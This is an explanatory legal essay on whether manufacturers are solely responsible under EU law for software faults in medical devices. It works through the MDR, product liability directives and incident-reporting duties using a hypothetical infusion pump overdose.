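# Manufacturer liability for software faults in medical devices under EU law: is the manufacturer solely responsible?

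## Device rules, liability rules and the parties to a software fault

Two bodies of EU law apply to medical devices. Safety law determines whether a pacemaker, scanner or diagnostic app may be sold, and what its manufacturer must do before and after the sale. Liability law determines who pays when a patient is harmed. Both focus mainly on the manufacturer, but their tests differ, so a company can breach safety law without being liable for harm, or be liable despite complying with safety law. Whether the manufacturer is "solely responsible" for a software fault therefore depends largely on which body of law the question concerns.

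In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses infusion pumps, which feed a drug into a vein at a set rate. The manufacturer sends out a software update, and the hospital's technicians install it overnight. An outside supplier wrote part of the new version for the manufacturer, and that part mishandles decimal points. The next morning, a nurse sets a morphine infusion to 2.5 millilitres an hour. The screen shows 2.5, but the pump delivers 25. Nobody notices for forty minutes. The patient stops breathing but survives with brain damage.

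Six parties now have questions, and they are not the same questions:

- The patient wants to know whom she can sue, what she will have to prove, and whether the defendant can pay.
- The hospital chose the pump, installed the update and employs the nurse. It wants to know whether it shares the blame and whether it can pass the bill on.
- The manufacturer wants to know what it must tell the regulator, and whether a breach of the device rules will count against it in the patient's lawsuit.
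- The software supplier has never dealt with the patient. It wants to know whether she can reach it directly, or whether it answers only to the manufacturer under their contract.
- The notified body, usually a private company that a member state has designated to assess higher-risk devices before sale, approved the pump. It wants to know whether that approval exposes it to a claim.
- The competent authority, the national regulator for medical devices, needs to find out whether the same update is running in other hospitals. Damages are not its business.

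### When software is a medical device

The device rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation or MDR. Article 2(1) defines a medical device as an instrument, appliance, piece of software or other article that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose in human beings, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease, and that does not work mainly in the way a drug does. The "intended purpose" is the use that the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and in the clinical evaluation. The manufacturer's own description of its product therefore largely determines whether the MDR applies.

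"Manufacturer" also has a fixed meaning, which is the person who makes a device, or has it designed or made, and markets it under their own name or trademark. In the pump case, the manufacturer is the company whose name is on the casing, even though someone else wrote the faulty code.

The leading judgment on software is the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), which lawyers call Snitem after the French trade association that started the case. France required a national certificate for software that helps doctors write prescriptions. Snitem and Philips France asked the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to annul the requirement. They argued that some of this software was already a medical device bearing the CE mark, the manufacturer's sign that a product meets EU rules, and that a member state may not impose further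 requirements on such a product. The Conseil d'État asked the EU court whether software that never acts on a patient's body can be a medical device.

The Court held that a program can be a medical device if it compares a patient's own data with the drug the doctor wants to prescribe and warns of contraindications, interactions or excessive doses. The manufacturer must have intended the software for a specifically medical purpose, and use in a medical setting is not enough. A program that only stores and transmits records, or only gives the doctor the name of a generic equivalent, is not a device. Where a product mixes medical and non-medical modules, only the medical ones need the CE mark.

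Minssen, Mimler and Mak's *When Does Stand-Alone Software Qualify as a Medical Device in the European* treats Snitem as the Court's first decision on that question. The Court was interpreting an older device directive, but recital 19 of the MDR contains the same rule in nearly the same words, so the Court's reasoning also applies to the MDR.

Ludvigsen, Nagaraja and Daly (2021), in *When Is Software a Medical Device?*, objected that under a test based on the manufacturer's description, a company could escape the MDR by declaring that its app has no medical purpose, even if patients and doctors continue to use it for treatment. They proposed also considering "indirect intention", meaning what the software measures, analyses and can do in practice. Software would then count as a medical device if either the stated or the indirect intention pointed to one.

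The Court of Justice has since considered function, though somewhat differently, in its judgment of 2 July 2026 in Diagramm Halbach. The case concerned blank hospital wristbands, whose maker had advertised that identifying patients with them could make medication and transfusions safer. As the law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Is my product a medical device?* (2026), the Court held that the manufacturer's presentation is not enough to make a product a medical device, because the product must also objectively perform a medical function. A wristband that only identifies the patient does not perform one. For software, another law firm, Sidley, in *Is my product a medical device?*, distinguished tools that record or format information from tools that calculate risks, recommend treatment or suggest doses.

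The ruling only partly gives Ludvigsen and colleagues what they wanted. The Court made function a second condition alongside the stated purpose, which kept the product in that case out of the MDR. It did not have to decide how to treat an app that does medical work while disclaiming a medical purpose.

The pump itself is clearly a device under the MDR, because its manufacturer sells it for treatment and Article 1(9) covers devices for administering medicines. The morphine stays under medicines law. The software inside the pump needs a little more care, and the working document for it is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), or MDCG 2019-11. The Commission chairs the Group, which consists of member state representatives. Its guidance is not binding, though national authorities may well follow it.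 The European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) dates the current revision to 17 June 2025.

The Group distinguishes software with its own medical purpose from software that only drives or influences hardware. An app that calculates a patient's insulin dose is the first kind, wherever it runs. The pump's control program, which converts the rate the nurse typed into the movement of a motor, is the second kind, and assessors treat it as part of the pump. The MDR covers both. The Group reserves the term "medical device software" for the first kind, although in a broad sense the term covers both. Danger is not part of the test, so a hospital scheduling system can cause a disaster by sending the wrong patient to surgery and still not be a medical device.

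According to Osborne Clarke's *EU confirms app stores and developers are subject to medical device laws* (2025), the revision expressly covers artificial intelligence, requires a precise intended purpose for every medical function, and covers modular software in more detail. The manufacturer is still responsible for deciding whether its software is a device and which risk class it belongs to.

The Medical Device Coordination Group now tells manufacturers to keep non-medical functions within the assessment where the medical function depends on them, and to look at how a product takes in data and presents its output. This clearly covers the pump's fault in reading decimal points, even though the passage on modules in Snitem might seem to let the manufacturer exclude the supplier's code as a mere display component. The Group also expects the manufacturer to examine every software change for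 its effect on the product's status and class.

A device's class, from I (the lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III, determines how much outside scrutiny it gets before sale. Software that drives a device takes the device's class, so if the pump is in class IIb, its control program is too. Under Rule 11, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, or higher if a wrong decision could cause serious or irreversible harm. In the Group's example, a laser skin scanner is in class IIa on its own, but the software that drives it and analyses its images for melanoma is in class III.

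These boundaries may change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro* (2025), published in December and not yet law, would put some software in lower classes. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), the main benefit for the companies concerned is that they would no longer need a notified body's assessment.

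### What may be sold, and who pays

The MDR is a regulation, whereas the EU's product liability law is a directive. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive sets a result that each state must achieve through its own national law. Ludvigsen and colleagues describe the old device directive as partially fragmented for this reason. Pump manufacturers in Denmark and France therefore work from the same MDR text, but a patient brings her claim under Danish or French law, with that country's procedure and methods of calculating damages.

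Safety law also has a different subject, the device and its access to the market. Under Article 5(1) of the MDR, a device may go on sale only if it complies with the regulation "when duly supplied and properly installed, maintained and used". If the pump does not comply, the competent authority can have it withdrawn or banned. This protects future patients but does not pay for the care of the patient already injured.

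According to recital 31 of the MDR, people can claim compensation for damage from a defective device under "applicable Union and national law", so manufacturers must have enough financial cover for their potential liability. The recitals, which explain a law's provisions but are not rules themselves, also describe a case in which the MDR itself provides for liability. If a manufacturer outside the EU has failed in its general obligations, its authorised representative, the EU-based person who acts for it, can be liable for a defective device jointly with the manufacturer and the importer. So even under the device rules, the manufacturer may not be solely responsible. Article 1(15) leaves national law on the delivery of medical care unchanged, and the patient's complaint about the hospital's technicians or nurse falls mainly under that law.

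A manufacturer can comply with the device rules and still be liable for an injury, for example if a pump that meets the regulator's requirements hurts someone through an error that no reasonable test would have caught. It can also break the rules without incurring that liability, for example if a pump is sold without a valid certificate but never hurts anyone.

Liability law has two main forms. Fault-based liability is a duty to pay for harm caused by acting carelessly or breaking a rule. The patient would win by proving that the manufacturer released the update without the tests a careful company would have run, and that this caused her injury. Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm from a defect, whether or not anyone was careless. The patient would win by proving that a pump that delivers ten times the set dose lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the overdose injured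 her. She would not have to prove how the company tested its code, but she would still have to prove the defect, which can be hard with software.

The two bodies of law grew up separately:

- In 1985 the Community adopted Directive 85/374/EEC, the 1985 Directive, which made producers strictly liable for defective products. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* describes its aim as a fair balance between consumers and producers.
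- In 1993 came Directive 93/42/EEC on medical devices. A 2007 amendment made clear that software can be a device in its own right, and this was the text before the Court in Snitem.
- In April 2017 the European Parliament and Council adopted the MDR to replace it. The new rules should have applied from May 2020, but the legislators postponed them for a year because of the pandemic, and they took effect on 26 May 2021.
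- In 2024 the EU adopted a new product liability law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the 2024 Directive, which names software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 Directive continues to govern the older ones.

A pump that reached the market in 2023 therefore starts out under the 1985 Directive, even if it injures a patient in 2028. Hospitals keep such equipment for years, so courts will apply both directives for some time.

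### Four views of who answers

Lawyers give four main answers to the patient's question. Kaspar Rosager Ludvigsen and Shishir Nagaraja, two of the three authors who wanted a wider reading of "intention", hold that the manufacturer alone is responsible for the device. It created the pump and must monitor it in use, and a breach of those duties should help the patient win damages under national law. They call this "sole responsibility", a claim about who answers to regulators that does not by itself rule out suing others. A narrower reading accepts the duties but treats them as owed only to the regulator, so a manufacturer that breached them could lose its market without the patient gaining anything. The third view treats the breach as largely irrelevant because liability depends on a defect, and an unsafe pump is defective whatever the state of the company's paperwork. The fourth spreads responsibility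 over everyone who contributed to the overdose, including the supplier that wrote the code and the hospital that installed it.

The patient may go uncompensated under any of them. She cannot inspect the pump's software, and the companies that can are the ones she would be suing. Even if she establishes what went wrong, the liable company may have neither the assets nor the insurance to pay her.

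## The case for sole responsibility: the manufacturer as creator and controller

The argument for sole responsibility comes from a paper about attacks on surgical robots, so it needs some adapting to apply to a pump that misreads decimal points. *Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures* (Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, 2022) examines what an injured patient can do when someone attacks a robot during an operation and nobody can identify the attacker. The surgeon steers the robot from a console, and a network carries the commands to instruments inside the patient. An intruder who alters the commands can make an instrument jump or stop. The patient cannot sue an unidentified attacker, and the paper concentrates on the manufacturer because of its central role in the robot's life cycle.

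Engineers usually distinguish safety failures, in which a machine goes wrong by itself, from security failures, in which somebody makes it go wrong. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja treat a security failure as a safety failure whenever it can injure someone, because an instrument that moves unexpectedly does the same damage whether a fault or an attacker caused it. They also rely on the Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance on cybersecurity, which treats security risks as risks to safety. They therefore conclude that the technical requirements in Annex I of the MDR cover attacks as well as breakdowns, but they were bothered that this link between security and safety depends on non-binding guidance.

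Annex I is binding because Article 5(2) obliges every device to meet the requirements in the annex that apply to it. The annex lists information security among the principles of software development and requires devices to resist unauthorised access as far as possible.

The pump's fault is an ordinary safety failure with no attacker involved, which makes the argument simpler to apply. If a manufacturer must answer for harm that a stranger causes by exploiting its robot, it should presumably also answer for harm from code that it ordered, accepted and released.

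The paper lists five sets of obligations: risk management, quality management, sole responsibility for the device, financial cover for claims, and the technical requirements of Annex I. It groups four paragraphs of Article 10 under "sole responsibility": paragraph 1 on design and manufacture, paragraph 12 on correcting devices that break the rules, paragraph 13 on reporting incidents, and paragraph 14 on cooperating with the authorities. It describes the manufacturer as the device's creator and controller, and as the regulator's partner. All four paragraphs still had their 2017 wording in the consolidated text of 1 January 2026 (European Union, 2026).

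The strongest form of the argument is that the manufacturer decides what the device is and how it works, and after the sale keeps the means to learn about faults and correct them. The MDR imposes duties on the manufacturer in both roles, as creator and as controller. On this argument, when software fails in a way that the manufacturer could have prevented or mitigated, the manufacturer has broken a legal rule, and the patient can rely on that breach in a national court. The argument depends on the MDR alone except for this last step, which depends on national law and is examined in a later section.

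Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja read the duty as covering accessories but not generic software, which the manufacturer need only keep updated. That exception would not help the manufacturer here, because the supplier wrote its code for the pump. It would matter if the decimal fault were in an off-the-shelf library that thousands of other products use. But Article 10(1) contains no such exception, and the manufacturer's technical file must include evidence that it validated the software "as used in the finished device". A company that builds a stock library into a pump has made that library part of the pump. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja come close to this view when they warn that a manufacturer could disclaim responsibility for its own choice to use other people's software.

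### What the manufacturer signs

The word "sole" is absent from the four paragraphs but appears in the rules on the EU declaration of conformity, the document in which a manufacturer states that its device meets the law. Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)* reproduces Annex IV, which requires a statement that the declaration is "issued under the sole responsibility of the manufacturer".

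Under Article 10(6), the manufacturer draws up the declaration and affixes the CE mark only after demonstrating compliance through the assessment procedure for its class of device. A notified body takes part in the assessment of the class IIb pump in the earlier example, but the manufacturer still makes the declaration itself.

By signing the EU declaration of conformity, the manufacturer assumes responsibility under Article 19(3) for compliance with the MDR and all other EU legislation that applies to the device. Under Article 19(1), it must update the declaration continuously. It must also keep the declaration and the technical file available to the authorities for at least ten years after it sells the last device the declaration covers, or fifteen for implants. Article 15 requires the manufacturer to have within the company a qualified "person responsible for regulatory compliance", who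 must ensure that the company checks its devices before release and keeps the file and the declaration up to date. Small companies may use an outside person, provided that person is permanently at their disposal.

Suppose the pump's manufacturer signed the declaration in 2023, before the update that changed how the pump converts a typed number into a flow of morphine. Because the manufacturer must continuously update the declaration, it cannot easily argue that its signature covered only the old code. If it leaves the declaration in place, it is in effect still asserting that the pump, as it now runs, meets the requirements, which neither the supplier nor the hospital has asserted.

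However, "sole" is standard wording. The template in *ANNEX IV EU declaration of conformity (No Xxxx)*, part of Directive 2014/30/EU on electromagnetic compatibility, contains nearly the same sentence, so makers of ordinary electrical equipment sign it too. According to recital 25 of the MDR, the device rules should follow the EU's general framework for marketing products. The sentence is therefore weak evidence that the legislators meant something special for medical devices, and even weaker evidence that they meant to decide who pays damages.

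EU documents also use "sole responsibility" in a narrower sense. The European Commission's 2012 proposal for new rules on in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood, describes most of these tests as being assessed "under the sole responsibility of the manufacturer", while a notified body examines the high-risk ones. There, "sole" means that no outsider checks the product. It cannot mean that in the pump's declaration, because a notified body did check the pump. It can mean that the manufacturer alone makes the promise in the declaration, even though the notified body issued a certificate.

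### The creator's duties and the pump update

Article 10(1) requires the manufacturer to ensure, when it places a device on the market, that the device has been designed and manufactured in accordance with the MDR, regardless of who designed it. The technical file must identify every site where design or manufacture takes place, including those of suppliers and subcontractors, but listing a supplier does not transfer the manufacturer's obligations to it.

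Section 21 of Annex I, which Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja had less reason to look at, fits the pump best. It covers devices that supply a patient with energy or substances. The user must be able to set the amount, and the device must maintain it, accurately enough to keep the patient safe. The device must also have a means of preventing or signalling a dangerous dose. A pump that shows 2.5 and delivers 25 fails the accuracy requirement. If it did so for forty minutes without an alarm, it probably also fails the requirement to prevent or signal a dangerous dose.

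The manufacturer's best reply is that the pump complied with Article 10(1) on the day of sale and that the article requires nothing more. Article 10(1) applies when a device goes on the market or into service, and the hospital had been using this pump for some time before the update. Even if this argument is correct, it helps the manufacturer little, because its risk management and quality management duties continue after the sale.

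**Risk management.** Article 10(2) requires a risk management system, and section 3 of Annex I describes it as a continuous process over the whole life of the device. For the update, the steps would look like this:

- The manufacturer writes a risk management plan for the pump and identifies the known and foreseeable hazards. A tenfold overdose from a misplaced decimal point is an obvious hazard for a machine that turns typed numbers into doses.
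- It estimates and evaluates the risks, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. The nurse typed the right number, so misuse does not come into it.
- It eliminates or controls those risks in a fixed order of priority: safe design, then protective measures such as alarms, then warnings and training. Correcting the code comes before adding an alarm, and a line in the manual telling nurses to watch the drip comes last.
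- It feeds what it learns from production and use back into its estimates, and changes the controls if necessary. A complaint from another hospital about odd flow rates after the update should reopen the file.

The annex does not require a device to be free of risk. Under section 2, reducing a risk "as far as possible" means reducing it without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and section 4 allows a residual risk that is judged acceptable. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja write that manufacturers must eliminate or control every kind of attack that could injure someone, which is correct only if "control" allows an acceptable risk to remain. An overdose alone therefore does not prove that the manufacturer's risk management was inadequate. With the decimal fault, however, the manufacturer would struggle to name any benefit that patients would have lost if it had corrected the code.

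Article 10(9) requires the manufacturer to run a quality management system in proportion to the class and type of device. It therefore regulates the company, whereas Annex I mostly regulates the product. Among many other things, the system must cover product development, the management of modifications, and the "selection and control of suppliers and sub-contractors".

A competent authority investigating the update would want to know why the manufacturer chose this outside supplier, what specification it gave, how it checked the code on delivery and who approved the release. If the manufacturer replied that the supplier wrote the faulty lines, the authority would ask more about how it controls its suppliers. The reply still has some value, because even a careful manufacturer with a good quality system can miss a supplier's error and ship a faulty pump. In that case the manufacturer may have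 complied with Article 10(9) even though the pump fails Annex I.

The technical file should show which of these happened. Annex II requires it to describe how the manufacturer developed the software and to contain evidence of its validation. That evidence will typically include summary results of tests done before final release, both in-house and in a real or simulated user environment. It must also address every hardware configuration named in the instructions. Testing the supplier's module alone would not be enough, and someone should have loaded the new version onto a pump, entered 2.5 and measured how much the pump delivered.

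Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja rely most on section 17 of Annex I, which covers programmable devices and software. Section 17.1 requires the manufacturer to design for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with the intended use. The pump could meet the first two requirements and still fail the third. If it delivers ten times the set rate every time, it is repeatable, and it may run for years without crashing, but it does not perform as intended.

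Section 17.1 also requires the manufacturer to take appropriate steps to eliminate or reduce the risks that follow from a "single fault condition", an engineering term for the state of a device in which one thing has gone wrong. The two authors read this as a duty to eliminate or reduce any single fault that comes to light, and they think "fault" should include an attack. The provision's wording, however, concerns the consequences of a fault and requires a device to stay as safe as possible even when one part has failed, which is a more useful rule for the patient. If the decimal routine misreads the rate, something independent of it should catch the error, such as a flow sensor whose reading the pump compares with the number on the screen. On this view the manufacturer has to explain both the error in the code and the absence of anything to stop it from reaching the patient.

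Section 17.2 requires software to be developed in line with the "state of the art", taking into account the development life cycle, risk management, information security, verification and validation. Verification checks the software against its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja take the state of the art to include regular updates and maintenance. They also think it limits the manufacturer's duty, since a manufacturer need not do what its industry does not yet know about or expect, and they think no manufacturer can defend against a hostile state. Neither limit excuses a decimal-point error, because programmers have known for decades how to test for one.

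The manufacturer may have a better defence under Article 8. If a device conforms to a harmonised standard (a European technical standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal), it is presumed to meet the requirements which that standard covers. But a measured tenfold overdose would be strong evidence against the presumption.

Section 17.4 requires the manufacturer to set out the minimum hardware, network characteristics and IT security measures that the software needs to run as intended, and section 23.4 requires the manufacturer to include them in the instructions for use. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja worry that this lets manufacturers set their own standard, perhaps too low to stop a sophisticated attack. A manufacturer could also set demanding conditions and later blame a hospital for missing one. If the instructions had limited the update to a newer model of pump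 and the technicians had installed it on an old one, the manufacturer would have a real argument for blaming the hospital. But here the software misread the number on a pump for which the manufacturer intended it.

### Why one party should answer

There are also practical reasons to hold a single party responsible, and most of them concern information. The manufacturer holds the design files, test results and complaints. The hospital knows how its own pumps behave, and the supplier knows its own module, but possibly neither knows how the module interacts with the rest of the pump. Recital 34 of the MDR similarly places the supervision of manufacture and later monitoring inside the manufacturer's organisation. The patient is in the weakest position because, as Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja point out, she starts a lawsuit without the design documents that could show what went wrong.

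Access to the code also supports sole responsibility. The hospital's technicians can install or decline an update, but they normally cannot read the code, let alone rewrite it. The supplier can correct its own module but cannot send the correction to the pumps. Only the manufacturer can carry out every step, from finding and correcting the fault to testing the result and sending it to every hospital that has the pump.

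The reason the two authors stress most is the manufacturer's ability to prevent harm. They argue that only the manufacturer can effectively prevent some failures, so they expect a Danish judge to disregard a contract term in which the manufacturer disclaims liability. The underlying idea, common in liability law, is that a duty does most good when it falls on whoever can act on it.

Holding one party responsible also prevents disputes over blame from delaying a response. If each company were responsible only for its own contribution, the manufacturer could blame the supplier's code, the supplier could blame the manufacturer's specification, and both could blame the hospital for installing the update overnight without a trial. A court can take three years to resolve that dispute, but a regulator that wants the update off other hospitals' pumps the same night needs one company that must act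 regardless of who is at fault. The manufacturer can still try to recover its costs from the supplier under their contract.

These are good reasons, but they have limits. A manufacturer does not control a hospital's network, and Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja accept that when an attacker takes over a robot through that network, sometimes only the hospital could have prevented it. In that case, they say, a lawsuit against the manufacturer would probably fail. The argument from prevention therefore supports holding the manufacturer responsible for the device, but it weakens as the cause moves further from the device.

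They also doubt whether the duties will change behaviour. A manufacturer might still prefer to let accidents happen and leave the courts to deal with them. Making one party responsible achieves little unless someone enforces its duties, and the authors found nothing in the MDR that requires regulators to employ security specialists.

### How far the word "sole" reaches

The device rules give some support to the idea of sole responsibility. A manufacturer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative, and Article 11(4) lists the duties it may not delegate to that representative, including design and manufacture, risk management, quality management, the declaration of conformity and the correction of non-compliant devices. Of the four paragraphs that Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja group together, only Article 10(1) and Article 10(12) are on the list. It omits the reporting system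 in Article 10(13) and the cooperation in Article 10(14), and Article 11(3) gives the representative a part in supplying documents to the authorities and cooperating with them. Their label of sole responsibility therefore fits the manufacturer's roles as creator and controller better than its role as the regulator's partner.

The European Union also requires importers and distributors to check for the CE mark and the declaration of conformity, but not to examine the code. Under Article 16, anyone who modifies a device already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The hospital might have taken on those obligations if its technicians had patched the pump's code themselves, but they installed the manufacturer's own update, so the manufacturer remained responsible.

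The statement in Annex IV is about issuing a declaration, and Article 19(3) is about compliance. Neither determines who can be sued for damages. Article 10(16), like recital 31, leaves compensation to other law.

Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja expect makers of accessories to bear liability alongside the manufacturer of the robot, and they see the hospital as the right defendant when its own security failed. They recommend Denmark's public compensation scheme as the safest and quickest route for the patient, and the manufacturer is not a party to those cases. They also complain that Article 10(16) of the MDR weakens the harmonisation a regulation should bring, because it leaves compensation to the member states. This complaint suggests they do not think the MDR settles who pays.

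## Reporting faults and cooperating with regulators

Paragraphs 12 to 14 of Article 10 of the MDR are the basis for the manufacturer's role as controller after the sale. Paragraph 13 only requires the manufacturer to have a system for recording and reporting incidents, and Articles 83 to 89 set out the details. Under the older directives, several of the manufacturer's duties, including incident reporting, appeared only in annexes. According to recital 29, the European Union moved them into the articles to make them easier to apply.

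Article 10(12) applies when a manufacturer believes, or has reason to believe, that a device it has supplied does not comply with the MDR, even if the device has not hurt anyone. The manufacturer must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the device, as appropriate. A withdrawal stops distributors from supplying devices they still hold, while a recall brings back devices from the hospitals that use them. If the fault is in software, a corrected version often makes a recall unnecessary, although hospitals may have to stop using their pumps until it arrives.

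The manufacturer must tell its distributors, and any authorised representative and importers, about the problem. If the device presents a serious risk, the manufacturer must also immediately inform the competent authority of every member state where it supplied the device, and the notified body that issued the certificate.

Article 10(12) is narrower than Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's description of it as a duty to relay any non-compliance. If the pump's label gives an old address for the manufacturer, the manufacturer must correct the label and tell its distributors, but Article 10(12) does not require it to tell the authority, because there is no serious risk.

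Under Article 83(4), a manufacturer must take preventive or corrective action and inform the authorities concerned if its own monitoring reveals a need for such action. The paragraph sets no threshold of serious risk. Together, the two provisions come close to the duty that the two authors describe, at least for faults that the manufacturer finds by monitoring its devices.

### Monitoring the pumps in use

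Article 83 of the MDR requires the manufacturer to have a post-market surveillance system for collecting and analysing information about a device throughout its life. The manufacturer must gather this data actively and systematically, rather than simply wait for complaints. It then uses the data to update the risk file, the instructions and the clinical evaluation, and to decide whether the device needs correcting. The purpose, according to Recital 32, is to feed experience from use back into production.

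Article 84 requires the manufacturer to work from a written plan, and Annex III lists what the plan must cover. Its sources of information include serious and minor incidents, user complaints, technical literature and public information about similar devices. The plan must also set thresholds at which the manufacturer will reassess the balance of benefit and risk, and explain how the manufacturer will trace devices that need correction.

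Tracing the pump's software means knowing which version each hospital has installed. The European Union expects the unique device identifier, a code on every device, to improve incident reporting and help manufacturers correct the right devices. But a code printed on a pump in 2023 does not show which software version a hospital installed in 2026. Unless the manufacturer keeps its own installation records, it will have to warn every hospital that owns the pump.

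The manufacturer must also report its findings. For a class I device, Article 85 requires a report that the manufacturer updates when necessary. For higher classes, Article 86 requires a "periodic safety update report", which the maker of a class IIb pump must update at least once a year. This report gives the manufacturer's conclusions on benefit and risk, its corrective actions, its sales, and an estimate of the number and characteristics of the people using the device. The notified body receives the report, and the competent authority can ask for it. The sales figures matter because twelve complaints would be alarming if the manufacturer had sold 200 pumps but might not be if it had sold 40,000.

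### Which faults the manufacturer must report

The MDR distinguishes an incident from a serious incident. An incident is any malfunction or deterioration in the performance of a device on the market. It also includes inadequate information from the manufacturer, undesirable side-effects and errors in use caused by the device's ergonomic features. If a nurse entered 25 because the screen showed the decimal point too faintly, that would be an incident, and the manufacturer could not dismiss it as the nurse's mistake.

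An incident is serious if it led, might have led or might lead to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. "Might have led" covers near misses, such as a pump that delivers harmless saline at ten times the set rate. Nobody is injured, but the same fault could kill a patient on morphine.

Article 87 requires the manufacturer to report serious incidents to the competent authority, with an exception for expected side-effects that it has already documented and quantified. There are three deadlines, all counted from the day on which the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident:

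| Type of serious incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious public health threat | 2 days |
| Death, or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. The manufacturer must report immediately once it has established that its device caused the incident, or that a causal link is reasonably possible. For a death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health, it must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. If it is unsure whether an incident is reportable, it must still report it within the deadline. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It therefore cannot delay the first report until its engineers have found the software fault.

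A careful manufacturer will have listed a tenfold overdose in its risk file, so it could argue that this kind of injury was not "unanticipated" and that it therefore had 15 days to report. On that reading, a company that analysed its risks well would have longer to report than one that had never considered the hazard. A manufacturer that reports within ten days avoids this dispute.

The manufacturer does not have to report minor incidents individually, but Article 88 requires it to report a statistically significant increase in their frequency or severity if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and make the risks unacceptable. Suppose the pump's plan predicts two false alarms a month for every thousand pumps, and after an update the rate rises to eight. Each false alarm is minor, but nurses who hear them constantly may start to ignore real ones. The manufacturer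 chooses the baseline, observation period and statistical method in its own plan, so it has considerable influence over when an increase becomes reportable.

The manufacturer must also report every field safety corrective action, which is a step it takes to prevent or reduce the risk of a serious incident with devices already supplied. It must report before acting, unless the matter is too urgent. It must also report an action taken outside the EU if the same device is on sale in the EU and the reason for the action is not confined to the other country.

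Hospitals and patients learn of the action from a field safety notice. Under Article 89(8), the notice must identify the affected devices, explain the malfunction and its risks without understating them, and state exactly what users must do. The manufacturer first sends a draft to the authority for comment, except in urgent cases.

The manufacturer depends on other people to tell it about faults. Importers and distributors must forward complaints to it immediately. Article 87(10) of the MDR requires member states to encourage hospitals and patients to report, but the MDR does not itself oblige them to do so. Some national laws, including Germany's, require professional users to report. When an authority hears of a suspected serious incident from a nurse or patient, it must inform the manufacturer, which must then report the incident or explain why it does not consider the incident serious.

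### The pump from the first complaint to the corrected software

With dates added, the pump case could run as follows. All the dates are in 2026.

- **2 March.** The manufacturer releases the update.
- **4 March.** A clinic complains that an updated pump emptied a bag of saline far too quickly. The patient is unharmed. This is already a serious incident, because the fault might have led to a death with another drug, and the manufacturer has until 19 March at the latest to report it. Its service desk, however, logs the complaint as a possible faulty sensor.
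- **10 March.** In a second hospital, whose technicians installed the update overnight, the patient receives ten times the set dose of morphine. The hospital telephones the manufacturer that afternoon. The ten-day deadline runs to 20 March. But the same software is on pumps in many hospitals, so the manufacturer may be dealing with a serious public health threat, in which case the deadline is 12 March.
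- **11 March.** The manufacturer's engineers load the new version onto a test pump, enter 2.5 and measure 25. A causal link is now more than reasonably possible, so the manufacturer must report both incidents at once, even though it does not yet know why the code fails. It also tells hospitals to stop using the updated pumps or to reinstall the old version. That is a field safety corrective action, and it is urgent enough to start before the authority has received the report on it.
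- **12 March.** The manufacturer sends a field safety notice to every affected hospital, in the languages that the member states require. The notice has to state that the pump can deliver ten times the displayed rate. A vague reference to "flow deviations" would understate the risk.
- **13 to 29 March.** The supplier corrects its module. The manufacturer tests the whole pump again, updates the risk file and finds out whether the notified body has to approve the change.
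- **30 March.** The manufacturer releases the corrected version. This time it has reported the action in advance and sent the authority a draft of the second notice.
- **May.** The manufacturer sends its final report, with the cause and the corrective measures. The episode will also appear in the next periodic safety update report.

From 10 March the manufacturer is investigating an accident in which it has an obvious interest, and Article 89 places some controls on the investigation. The manufacturer must investigate without delay, but it must inform the authority before altering the device in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It should therefore not install the old software on the injured patient's pump, or clear the pump's log, until it has done so. The authority monitors the investigation and can intervene or open an independent one. It also assesses the risk itself,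 including how likely the fault is to recur and whether the manufacturer's correction is adequate.

The most important days for the patient are those between the first complaint on 4 March and her injury on 10 March. The manufacturer could have reported the complaint as late as 19 March and still met the outer deadline, so only a prompt investigation and correction would have helped her. Article 10(12) requires immediate correction, but only once the manufacturer has reason to believe that the pump does not comply, and a single complaint about an empty saline bag might or might not be enough. A lawyer for the patient would therefore probably focus more on how the service desk handled that complaint than on whether the report reached the authority on time.

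### Cooperation and the authority's powers

Under the first part of Article 10(14), the manufacturer must give a competent authority, on request, all the information and documents needed to show that the device complies. For the pump, these would include the risk file, the specification for the supplier's module and the results of the software tests. The authority in the manufacturer's home country can also require free samples, or access to the device where providing samples is impracticable. At an authority's request, the manufacturer must cooperate on any corrective action to eliminate or reduce the risks the device poses.

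If the manufacturer refuses to cooperate, or hands over incomplete or incorrect documents, the authority may restrict or prohibit sales of the device in its country, withdraw it or recall it. The measure can last until the manufacturer cooperates. The authority does not have to prove first that the device is dangerous, as long as it acts to protect public health and patient safety. Missing test records could be enough to stop a manufacturer from selling its device in that country.

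Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja write that the MDR gives regulators "immense powers", whose use may affect later lawsuits. Articles 93 to 97 set out most of these powers:

- **Checks and inspections (Article 93).** Authorities review documents, test samples and inspect premises, if necessary without notice. They can inspect suppliers and subcontractors as well as the manufacturer and, where necessary, the premises of professional users such as hospitals. They can also confiscate or destroy devices that present an unacceptable risk.
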